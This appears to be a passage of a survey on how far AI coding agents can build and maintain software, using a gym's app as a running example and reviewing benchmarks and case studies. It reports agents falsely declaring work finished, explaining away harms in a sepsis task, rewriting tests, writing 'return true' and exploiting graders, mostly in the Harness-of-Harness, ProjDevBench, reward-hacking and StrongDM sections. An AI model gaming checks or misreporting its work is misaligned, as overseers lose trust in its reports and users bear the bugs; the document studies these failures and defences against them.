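Documents alone did not keep the code organized, so the team added rules that software could enforce. It divided each area of the product into ordered layers, from basic data definitions to the user interface, and allowed dependencies in only one direction. In the gym's app, this rule would prevent the code that stores memberships from depending on the code that draws the pause screen.

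Programs called linters, which Codex also wrote, check these rules along with naming, file size and the format of logs. The team wrote the linters' error messages as repair instructions, so the agent gets the relevant guidance when it breaks a rule. Lopopolo notes that companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that teams using agents need it early.

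### Review and cleanup

Codex reviews its own change, then asks other agents to review it and responds to their comments until they all approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced code slowly, but defends it because agents can correct mistakes easily, while waiting for people causes long delays. That is reasonable for an internal test product, but it would be much harder to defend for the gym's payment code, where correcting the code does not undo a double charge.

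Agents copy the patterns they find, including the bad ones, so poor code spread. For a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they could not keep pace with the agents. They then wrote down "golden principles", such as using one shared function in place of several home-made versions, and checking the form of incoming data instead of guessing it. Background agents now regularly scan the code for violations, update the quality grades and propose repairs. Most of the repairs take an engineer less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

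By February 2026, given a single request, Codex could reproduce a reported bug, record a video of the failure, fix the bug, record a second video of the app working, open a pull request, respond to comments, fix broken builds, and merge the change. It brought in a person only when the work needed judgment. People still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and validated the results.

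The experiment is good evidence for the first degree of automation and fairly good evidence that a team can approach the second. It doesn't establish the second, because Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults reached users. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, objects that nearly all the measures OpenAI describes protect the internal quality of the code, and that OpenAI doesn't explain how the team verified that the product does what it should. The videos and browser tests provide some verification, but they rely on the agent's own judgment of whether it succeeded. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

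Lopopolo warns against assuming that other projects would get the same result without a similar investment, and he does not know how coherent such a codebase will stay over the years. Böckeler doubts that the investment would always be worthwhile for older software. Much of it is so irregular that adding strict checks could produce more warnings than anyone can handle. The gym is in a better position than most companies because its software does not exist yet. But it would need somebody else to build the environment its agents work in, since OpenAI's engineers spent five months on theirs.

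### How well agents use tools

OpenAI fitted one codebase to one agent. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how agents cope with services that nobody has arranged for them.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real connectors. A typical task offered 15 tools, of which about four were useful, and the request did not name any of them. To pass, a final answer had to cover at least 75% of the facts on a checklist. Meta's Muse Spark did best with 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%.

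An automatic diagnosis attributed only 36.7% of the failures to tool calls, such as choosing the wrong tool or not using one. In the rest, the model had misunderstood the task, stopped too soon or drawn the wrong conclusion from what it found. Stopping too soon accounted for 41.4% of GPT-5.4's failures but only 3.6% of the newer GPT-5.5's. Faulty conclusions made up 19.8% of GPT-5.5's failures, a larger share than for GPT-5.4. Every task came with working connectors and valid credentials, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a real agent would lack them.

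Agents did much worse on *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), which scores them by the effects of their actions, not by whether they called a fixed list of tools. The strongest agents solved only about half the tasks, and 31% were not solved by any model. Accuracy fell from 39% on the tasks that needed the shortest chains of tool calls to 13% on those that needed the longest. Building the pause button would take a long chain of calls involving the membership records, the payment company, the booking page and the tests.

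*MCP-Persona* (2026) tested agents on personal applications, and none scored above 50%. Email was easiest for most models. Collaboration platforms were harder, partly because an agent has to work out who or what a message refers to. For example, if an employee wrote "same deal as for Priya" about a refund, a search for "refund" would miss the message, and an agent that found it would still have to find out what Priya got.

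Newer models have come out since these tests, but a field test from November 2026 suggests the problem persists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results bear on the general ability to do a job with an employer's materials more than on connectors or software development.

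### What has improved since 2025

In May 2025, Erdil and colleagues listed basic things that agents lacked in the simulated workplaces where AI labs train them. The labs publish little about those environments, so the best evidence of progress comes from products and public benchmarks.

| Missing in May 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Search in Slack's connector | Available for messages, files, channels and people |
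| Notifications from Slack | Not among the connector's listed functions |
| Virtual machines and containers | OSWorld 2.0 runs in virtual machines, MCP-Atlas in containers |
| Internet access | Partial: live search services in MCP-Atlas, imitation websites in OSWorld 2.0 |
| Work with more than two participants | OpenAI's agents review one another's code; use in training is unclear |

In February, Slack (2026) announced its own connector, which can search a workspace's history and read whole discussions. That removes the most obvious gap. The lack of notifications matters more than it may seem, because a developer is notified when a colleague replies to her question, while an agent has to keep checking or rely on another program to start it. An engineer could write such a program in a day or so, and the other gaps in the table are similar. They all exist because nobody has built the missing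 part yet, and few people would object if someone did.

### Access that companies withhold

Agents lack some access because the owners of the systems deliberately withhold it. Slack bars unlisted apps from using its connector and lets a company's administrators decide which other apps to approve. It has separate permissions for searching public channels, private channels, group messages and direct messages, so a company can let an agent search only public channels.

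Slack also limits apps distributed outside its Marketplace. Through its ordinary programming interface, these apps can request channel history only once a minute and receive at most 15 messages each time, so reading 10,000 messages would take about 11 hours. Slack says the limit is meant to protect customers' data. A more capable model would be no faster, because the limit applies to the app.

The two kinds of gap overlap in practice. An agent may lack a credential because the login system is faulty or because someone decided to keep it out, and the remedy depends on which. According to Model Context Protocol, developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. Some of that time goes into fixing faults, and the rest into giving companies more precise control over access, which can make it easier for them to grant some access.

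The protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to have its connector ask before it creates a project that costs money or runs a query that would delete data. A company that strictly follows the specification's advice cannot reach the third degree of automation, however good its agents are. It could settle some questions in advance, by letting an agent read everything and restricting what it may change, and leave the harder decision about live systems to a person.

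Restricting agents' access also limits what they can know. OpenAI's solution of copying decisions into the repository works only for decisions that everyone working on the code may read. A company may have good reasons to keep a legal dispute or a planned acquisition out of its shared documents, even if it would change what engineers should build. Human engineers face the same restrictions, but a trusted one can ask a manager and get an answer in confidence.

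The gym has little of this trouble, since the owner controls the spreadsheet, the staff chat and the payment account, and could give the agent access to all of them in an afternoon. The difficulty is knowing which access the agent needs. To build the pause button, it has to see how the payment company records a suspended subscription, which it can learn from a test account or a replica of the service, but an owner who cannot tell a test key from a live one might hand over both.

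## Building a large system and changing it over time

With the right access, an agent could probably add a pause button to the gym's app in an afternoon. Building the whole service, from the booking calendar to the monthly charges, would take hundreds of changes, and agents would keep changing it for years. A project that long can fail even if each change is easy.

Agents forget what they were told. Suppose the owner mentions on the first day that founding members keep their old price for life. Forty sessions later, that remark is no longer in the agent's context, and if the agent tidies up the price table, it may start charging everyone the same price.

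Distant parts of a program also depend on one another. Suppose paused members can still book classes, and an agent fixes this by changing the function that decides whether a member is active. If a nightly clean-up job uses the same function to find people who have left, it will delete the paused members' records. If each change had a 1% chance of causing unnoticed damage like this, the chance of making 100 changes without any would be only 37% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

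During long runs, agents can also repair the same part repeatedly while other parts remain unbuilt, or announce that the work is finished when it isn't. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these failures and concludes that running an agent for longer does not solve the problem, because the hard part is making sure that each stretch of work builds on the last.

### Planning, building and testing in rounds

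Their system runs an ordinary coding agent over and over in three roles. If it were building the gym's service, a round would go like this:

1. **Plan.** The planner reads the specification, the current software and the evidence from the previous round. It picks at most three priorities, such as refunds for a mid-month pause, and writes down how a tester could see that each one works. It also lists what already works and has to stay working. It cannot edit the code.
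2. **Build.** The developer carries out the plan, and no other role can change the software. It checks how the relevant part behaves before editing anything, then tests it again after each meaningful change.
3. **Test.** The tester gets a frozen copy that it can read and run but cannot alter. It turns the specification and the plan into claims, such as "a member who pauses on the 14th gets half a month back", and tries them out. A claim counts as verified only if a log, a screenshot or some other record supports it. The tester lists everything else as a gap, including claims for which it found too little evidence.

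The software, A, and the evidence, E, carry over from each round to the next. The project starts with an empty folder and no evidence, and round t turns the pair (A_{t−1}, E_{t−1}) into (A_t, E_t). The specification stays the same throughout. The next planner needs E because the code alone would not show that refunds had failed twice or that the booking limits had already passed their tests.

Each plan has to repair outstanding problems and also add something new, which stops the project from turning into endless repair. The additions are small so that when a test fails, few changes could have caused it. The full system also saves every version, so it can go back to an earlier one after a serious regression (a change that breaks something that used to work). Yan and colleagues used this version control only in a longer project, not in their benchmark tests.

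Harness-of-Harness was tested with three pairings of a harness and a model on three benchmarks. In GameCraft-Bench, an agent builds a playable game from a written description. FrontierSWE has very large programming tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to rebuild the program. The table compares one ordinary run of each agent with three rounds of Harness-of-Harness.

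| Harness and model | GameCraft-Bench score (0–100) | FrontierSWE mean reward | ProgramBench hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 0.31 → 0.54 | 60.4% → 66.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 45.3% → 57.6% |
| Pi, MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 0.26 → 0.55 | 35.8% → 52.7% |

The average relative gain was 52.25%. Some of that gain comes from working longer. When Yan and colleagues told plain Codex to keep going for a second and a third pass, its score on the games rose from 49.6 to 58.2. But two rounds of Harness-of-Harness reached 64.8 while using fewer tokens than the three plain passes. After three rounds, the full system scored 71.5, compared with 63.4 if the planner never updated its first plan and 65.2 if it never received the tester's evidence. Yan and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, but the full system beat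 both of these versions on all 45 games.

They also ran Codex for ten rounds on FrontierSWE and report a rise from 22% to 72.67%. These percentages are easy to misread as the share of tasks solved. They are win rates, which measure how often one version of the software scored higher than the other versions that the same system produced. Later versions could win nearly every comparison even if each improvement was tiny. (The detailed results also put the starting point at 27.33%, and the tenth round was slightly below the ninth, at 76%.)

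The rounds helped least on the FrontierSWE tasks that most resemble building a large system. About 90% of Codex's gain over three rounds came from four tasks, including speeding up a video renderer and designing a training algorithm. On the four tasks that require writing a complete program to match an existing one, the mean reward rose only from 0.21 to 0.30, and the reward for rewriting Git stayed at 0.18.

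A likely reason is that the tester is another run of the same model as the developer. It starts with a fresh context and has no stake in the developer's claims, which should help when the developer declares success too early. But both may misread the specification in the same way.

### A game built in 70 rounds

Yan and colleagues also left the system running for several days, using Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, to build *Fusepoint*, a first-person shooter. They supplied a document that described a five-minute bomb-defusal mission with 18 enemies and gave conditions that a player could check. The agents had tools for operating a game engine and for finding or generating artwork. People intervened only to restore the network connection when it failed.

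After 70 rounds the game had a story, working combat, sound and two endings. The testers had recorded 81 issues, of which 65 were closed. The backlog grew during the first 27 rounds, as there was more to test, and began to shrink only after about round 49, when the agents were adding fewer features. Seventeen issues were reopened because a later change broke something the tester had already verified. The record of old issues made these regressions visible but did not prevent them.

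This is good evidence that agents can keep a project moving for days without human decisions, but much weaker evidence about business software. *Fusepoint*'s requirements never changed, and they were complete enough at the start that nobody had to ask about them. The game has no existing customers or records, and it doesn't depend on a payment company that may change its service. Sixteen open issues are tolerable in a free five-minute game, but at the gym, one of them could be a double charge, and a regression that lasted three rounds could affect every member. A project that lasted only days also can't show whether the code would still be manageable after five years.

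### Other projects built from nothing

Most coding benchmarks give an agent an existing program and one problem to fix. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead asks agents to build whole projects. Its 20 tasks, mostly in C++, come from undergraduate computer science courses and include a bookstore system and an interpreter for a small programming language. Five start from scratch, and the rest start from a partial codebase. Automatic tests determine 80% of the score, and a language model's review of whether the code follows the rules determines the other 20%.

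Codex with GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.85 out of 100. Across all the agents, only 27% of submissions passed every test, though an agent could submit several times on the same task. About 42% of submissions gave wrong answers and 14% were too slow.

Many of the agents' failures resembled a junior programmer's mistakes. Every agent that built a train-ticket system left out seat management. In the bookstore, a search for "math" also returned "mathematics", because agents matched parts of words. A contest system re-sorted every team after each result, even though only a few positions could have changed. Some agents finished their code and reported the job done without uploading the code to the shared repository.

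Agents tended to score lower on tasks where they took more steps (a correlation of −0.67). Hard tasks probably cause both the long runs and the low scores, so this doesn't show that taking more steps lowers scores, but it does suggest that agents often made no progress despite extra debugging.

These models date from 2025, and the newer results in Yan and colleagues' table come from different tasks, so we can't use them to measure how much agents have improved. One of those tasks is ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. GPT-5.5 passed 66.5% of the hidden tests on average after three rounds. That is impressive, but a gym could not open with software that did only two-thirds of what it should. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may have narrowed the gap.

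### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A single agent works on one thing at a time, so an obvious way to build something large is to use many agents at once. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, running on Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line.

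No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared repository, and if two claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second agent pick another. The agent then worked in its own copy of the repository, merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. A new session began immediately with an empty context, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes on the project's current status. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches as well.

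The result can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It also passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it has some serious defects:

- It relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The agents' own version of that stage produced more than 60 kilobytes of code, and Linux allows 32.
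- Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a runnable program, were still unreliable, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- It compiles many projects but not all, so it cannot simply replace an existing compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He thought the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Chris Lattner, whose work includes the widely used Clang compiler, was fairly impressed. In a review that Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner compares Claude's compiler to a competent textbook implementation, the sort a strong undergraduate team might build.

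Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he put a lot of work into the tests. He found good test suites, watched for mistakes the agents kept making and wrote new checks to catch them. Towards the end, when agents were frequently breaking old features, he added a system that tested every change before accepting it. He also had to intervene when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Up to then, each agent could take a different failing test. The kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler, so that each agent ran into different bugs.

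That solution needed a finished compiler to compare against. C also has a detailed standard and decades' worth of test suites. The gym has nothing like these, so its agents would have far fewer ways to detect their mistakes. The agents' compiler is therefore strong evidence that agents can write a large, intricate program, but weaker evidence that they could do so where nobody has yet worked out what counts as correct.

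### Why agents in teams check less

Splitting up the work can also mean that no agent takes responsibility for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

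The teams' programs missed many more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than 5 with two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model does alone, or from how a team did on a different task.

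Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some explained the problem away or left it to someone else. The manager had given each programmer one module, and the programmers mostly kept to their own, which is what users would ordinarily want.

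These habits appear to explain most of the gap on the sepsis task. Averaged over the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team did. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. But for the news recommender, the adjustment consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

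Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work did not consistently help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat sometimes helped. Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out what the system had to achieve and one programmer, who could change any file, was responsible for making sure the system achieved it. On the sepsis task, these teams did about as well as a single agent or slightly better.

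The experiment is a limited guide to software development because both programs were small enough for one agent to write, the programmers in the basic team could not message each other, and the scores measure how agents handled a forced trade-off rather than how many bugs they left behind. But the same thing could easily happen with ordinary bugs. If one agent writes the gym's pause button and another writes the monthly billing, each can test its own part thoroughly without anyone checking that a paused member isn't charged. In Harness-of-Harness, the tester has that job, which may be one reason the system works better than repeated passes by a single agent.

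### Changing software that already exists

Over the life of a program, most of the work goes into changing it. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 tasks built from the histories of seven established Python projects. The agent gets the code from one release and the notes for the next, and has to make all the changes the notes describe. In the original projects, these changes involved an average of 21 files per task. A task counts as solved only if the new features work and nothing else has broken, which takes an average of 874 tests to check.

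The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 25% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 23%, although it solves 73% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which each task is to fix a single reported problem. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar drop for an earlier model as a sign that success on isolated problems does not show that an agent can plan over a long period or preserve what already works.

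That may be so, but errors adding up across several changes could explain much of the drop. An agent that gets each separate change right 73% of the time would get four in a row right 28% of the time, and five 21% of the time. A release often bundles several changes, and SWE-EVO gives no credit for getting most of them right. Agents could therefore score 23% without any special weakness on long tasks. If this explains much of the drop, making agents more accurate on small changes would also make them much better at large ones.

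SWE-EVO also starts every task from code that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on their own designs. Each of its 36 problems has between three and eight stages. In one, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. In later stages it adds, in order, support for two more programming languages, search by code structure, automatic corrections and support for three further languages. An agent that wrote its first version around Python alone will have to redo a lot of it. Agents start each stage with the code from the previous one but no memory of writing it, and they never see the tests.

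None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages. This measure is harsh because tests from earlier stages carry over, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. The figure rises to 28.1% if only the tests for the new stage count, and to 66.8% if only the tests for features explicitly mentioned in the instructions count. The agents also got no reports of failure, whereas users of a real project would have complained after the first stage.

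Orlanski and colleagues measured the quality of the code in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* captures the tendency to keep adding to functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(number of lines)

Complexity is roughly the number of paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If the gym's app had one 100-line function with a complexity of 12 and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3, the large function would weigh 120 and the small ones 12 each, so erosion would be 50%.

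Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one of the worst cases, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept pasting in nearly identical code for each new option. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. The agents' code was about twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in those projects, and it got worse faster. The comparison of speed is rough because each stage adds a whole feature, while a change on GitHub can be any size.

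Telling the agents to write better code made a large difference to its quality, but didn't make it work better. These are the results for GPT-5.5, with the average GitHub project for comparison:

| Instruction | Stages fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Avoid a list of bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
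| Write a plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |
| (GitHub projects) | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

With either of the special instructions, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average GitHub project. So agents can write reasonably tidy code when told to, although in most cases it still deteriorated from stage to stage at about the same rate. But the tidier code passed fewer tests, which counts against the view that messy code makes agents fail at later stages. Eight stages may be too few for the mess to cause failures, or these two measures may miss the kinds of disorder that matter. The benchmark shows convincingly that agents' code gets messier, but it hasn't yet shown how much this harms their later work.

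### Whether agents can rewrite their way out

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now and make every later change harder. The usual worry is that agents add technical debt faster than anyone can remove it. OpenAI's team, for instance, needed agents to regularly scan its code for bad patterns, and Carlini assigned one of his agents to merge duplicate code.

Some programmers reply that the debt may soon stop mattering, because a fleet of agents could rewrite almost any program overnight. Lattner's review of the compiler supports part of this, describing rewriting and translating code as work that is passing from people to AI. Anthropic's move from Python to Rust is an example. Price is no obstacle for small programs. GPT-5.5's run through all 196 stages of SlopCodeBench cost about $296. The average cost of a stage roughly doubled between the start of a problem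 and its end, but the total is still trivial next to an engineer's salary. A rewrite can also produce a better design than the original, because the agent now knows which features were coming. For example, an agent rewriting the search tool after the fifth stage would have no reason to build it around Python.

The evidence so far is less favourable to frequent rewriting. Yan and colleagues tested a version of their system in which the developer started from an empty folder every round, but the planner kept the evidence from the previous attempt. It scored 63.7 on the games, compared with 71.5 when the developer kept the existing code, and used a third more tokens. The rebuilt games still beat three plain passes by Codex, so a list of what went wrong last time is useful even without the code. But those games were at most three rounds old and had little technical debt, so this is a weak test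 of rewriting a program that has accumulated debt for years.

ProgramBench is closer to the problem, since rebuilding a program from its behaviour is a kind of rewrite. An agent that reproduces only two-thirds of the tested behaviour should do better if it also has the old source code. It could find out what it had missed if it had a complete set of tests, but old programs seldom have one. Much of the code that looks unnecessary in them handles cases that caused trouble years ago, and nobody may remember which lines are still needed.

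After a rewrite, the new program also has to take over all the existing data without interrupting service to the gym's members. They have active subscriptions with the payment company, bookings for next week and records in whatever format the old program used. Agents could repeat this handover any number of times, but each handover puts the members' money at risk again.

The gym's software is small, so its owner could afford a full rewrite every year. The owner would first need a list of everything the service does for its members and a test for each item. Without the list and tests, the founding members would keep their old price only if an agent noticed the rule in the old code and realised it was deliberate.

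## Checking the work when no person reads the code

A list of everything the gym's software does, with a test for each item, is useful only if passing the tests means that the software works, and the gym's owner can't judge whether it does. Most software teams use code review, in which a second programmer reads each change before it joins the shared codebase. At the second degree of automation nobody reads the changes, so something else has to do the reviewer's job, and finding bugs is a smaller part of that job than it seems.

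### What a reviewer contributes

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection, citing research that found weaknesses in human review. In one study, reviewers mostly commented on style, suggested small improvements and asked what a change was for. Another study, at Microsoft, concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors in a program's logic. They were mainly useful for spreading knowledge and making the code easier to maintain.

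The questions about purpose matter because a reviewer can compare a change with what people wanted, even if nobody thought to write a test for it. Someone reviewing the gym's pause button might ask why it also cancels the member's bookings for next month. Developers in the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) named uncertain intent as a problem with AI-written changes, one that earlier research on code review had not found. They also named subtly incorrect code and authors who take no responsibility for maintaining a change.

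According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers now want evidence that an agent's change works, an explanation of its purpose, and a person who will answer for it before they read it closely. The last of these is hard to automate. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) points out that review spreads responsibility across a team, and that a tool can evaluate a change but cannot bear responsibility for it.

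Review also keeps people familiar with the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which many AI-written changes lead to hurried reviews, reviewers understand the codebase less, and their next reviews are worse. Fully automatic review is faster but removes this source of knowledge altogether. These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements, and they disagree about whether automatic review makes code better or worse. OpenAI's team, whose agents review one another's changes, tried to replace some of the lost knowledge with documents in the repository.

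### What reviewers reject

One estimate of what would get through without human reviewers is what they reject now. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines 9,428 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 489 popular Python projects. The projects merged 7,293 of them (77%), compared with about 85% of pull requests from people.

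Individual agents' rates vary widely around the average. The last column below gives each agent's estimated rate in a typical project, because some projects accept far more than others.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Estimated rate in a typical project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 219 | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 541 | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69.4% | 59.6% |
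| Devin | 1,355 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

Codex submitted nearly two-thirds of the pull requests. Without it, the overall rate would be about 55%. The rate also varied with the kind of work. Projects readily merged self-contained changes, such as typo fixes and build script updates, but were warier of changes that depended on the wider system or on shifting requirements.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged changes from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about unreviewed code, because the projects had already rejected the changes they didn't want. The data also end on 20 November 2025, so they include little code from the models that many programmers regard as the turning point.

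The study did not count the reasons for rejection, but others did. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests. Reviewers had abandoned 38% of them. Another 31% had a problem with the pull request as a whole, such as duplicating existing work. In 22%, the problem was in the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found visible technical failures, such as failing tests, in 35.7% of 353 rejections, other causes in 31.2%, and no identifiable cause in the rest.

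Reviewers often reject changes without explaining why. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear explanation for 67.9% of the rejections in its sample. It also found seven reasons that applied only to agents' changes, including excessive size and a lack of confidence in AI. So a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the code was wrong. But automatic tests would have let through some changes that projects had good reason to refuse, because a feature can work and still duplicate an existing one.

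Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, also reject many changes that pass the tests. In research from March 2026, four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 agent-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had merged.

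Some of the agents' fixes were merely untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem. Unlike human contributors, the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may well do better. If no person will read the code, some complaints about style also matter less.

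Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI warns that the tests in a project's pull request may be too strict for judging other solutions, because their author wrote them to confirm one particular change, and a correct fix may work differently.

### How wrong code passes a test

Suppose the gym refunds the unused part of a month when a member pauses. An agent writes the function below, and the only test covers a member who pauses on the 15th of a 30-day month after paying $60:

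```python
def refund(fee, day, days_in_month):
    return fee / 2

def test_refund():
    assert refund(60, 15, 30) == 30
```

The test passes, but the function ignores the date, so a member who pauses on the 28th gets $30 back instead of $4, and one who pauses on the 2nd gets $30 instead of $56. A programmer reading the code would see at once that it never uses `day`. Adding a test for the 28th would not ensure that the function is correct, since the agent could add a line that returns $4 on the 28th without fixing the other dates.

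An agent might write code that passes its tests without doing its job, either by mistake or because training rewarded it for passing tests. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent can do this in software tasks by finding the original fix in the project's history, changing the tests, or fitting its code to the tests it can see. The tests then pass, and the result alone does not show how the agent passed them. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long tasks, agents tried to exploit the grading on 15 of the 20 tasks audited, though no attempt earned a reward.

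*SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem by giving agents a specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature in isolation. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. The 30 tasks range from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

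SpecBench treats the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too harsh. Combining features is harder than building them separately, and even an honest programmer would make some mistakes doing it that the visible tests could not catch. But the cause hardly matters to the gym's owner, because either way a perfect score on the visible tests becomes less informative as the software grows.

### StrongDM's software factory

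In July 2025, StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling who can use a business's servers and databases, set up a team to see how far it could get without writing code by hand. McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, February 2026) gives the team's account. The team's two rules were that people must not write code and must not review it.

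McCarthy traces the idea to a new version of Claude 3.5 in October 2024. Before that, he writes, an agent working on the same program for a long time accumulated errors until the program stopped working. With the new model, long runs began to improve the software.

The team still made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents found shortcuts. One was `return true`, which makes a function report success whatever happens and so passes any test that checks only for success. Ordinary tests sit in the codebase, where an agent can rewrite them to match its code, so the team began writing *scenarios*, end-to-end accounts of what a user wants to achieve, and often kept them outside the codebase. Researchers similarly keep some data out of a model's training so they can test the model on it later.

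A language model judges the results of the scenarios. Much of StrongDM's software contains agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run, so a simple pass or fail would be misleading. The team instead measures *satisfaction*, the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

If the gym's owner used this method, the results might look like this:

| Scenario | Runs | Runs likely to satisfy the user |
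|---|---|---|
| A member pauses mid-month and gets the right refund | 50 | 49 |
| Two members try to book the last place in a class | 50 | 50 |
| A founding member comes back from a pause at her old price | 50 | 41 |
| A member replaces an expired card | 50 | 48 |

Satisfaction is (49 + 50 + 41 + 48) / 200, or 94%, even though nearly one in five returning founding members gets the wrong price. The figure also depends on how often the team runs each scenario. If the team ran the booking scenario 500 times and every run succeeded, satisfaction would rise to 638/650, or 98%, with no change to the software. The gym's owner would need to see each scenario's score separately and decide which scenarios must never fail. Refunds follow fixed rules, so the one wrong refund in 50 is more likely to be a bug (or an error by the judge) than acceptable variation.

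StrongDM's product works with other companies' services, which limit requests and may block an account whose activity looks heavily automated. To run the scenarios without these restrictions, the team had agents build working replicas of six services: Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. McCarthy reports that the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the replicas, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

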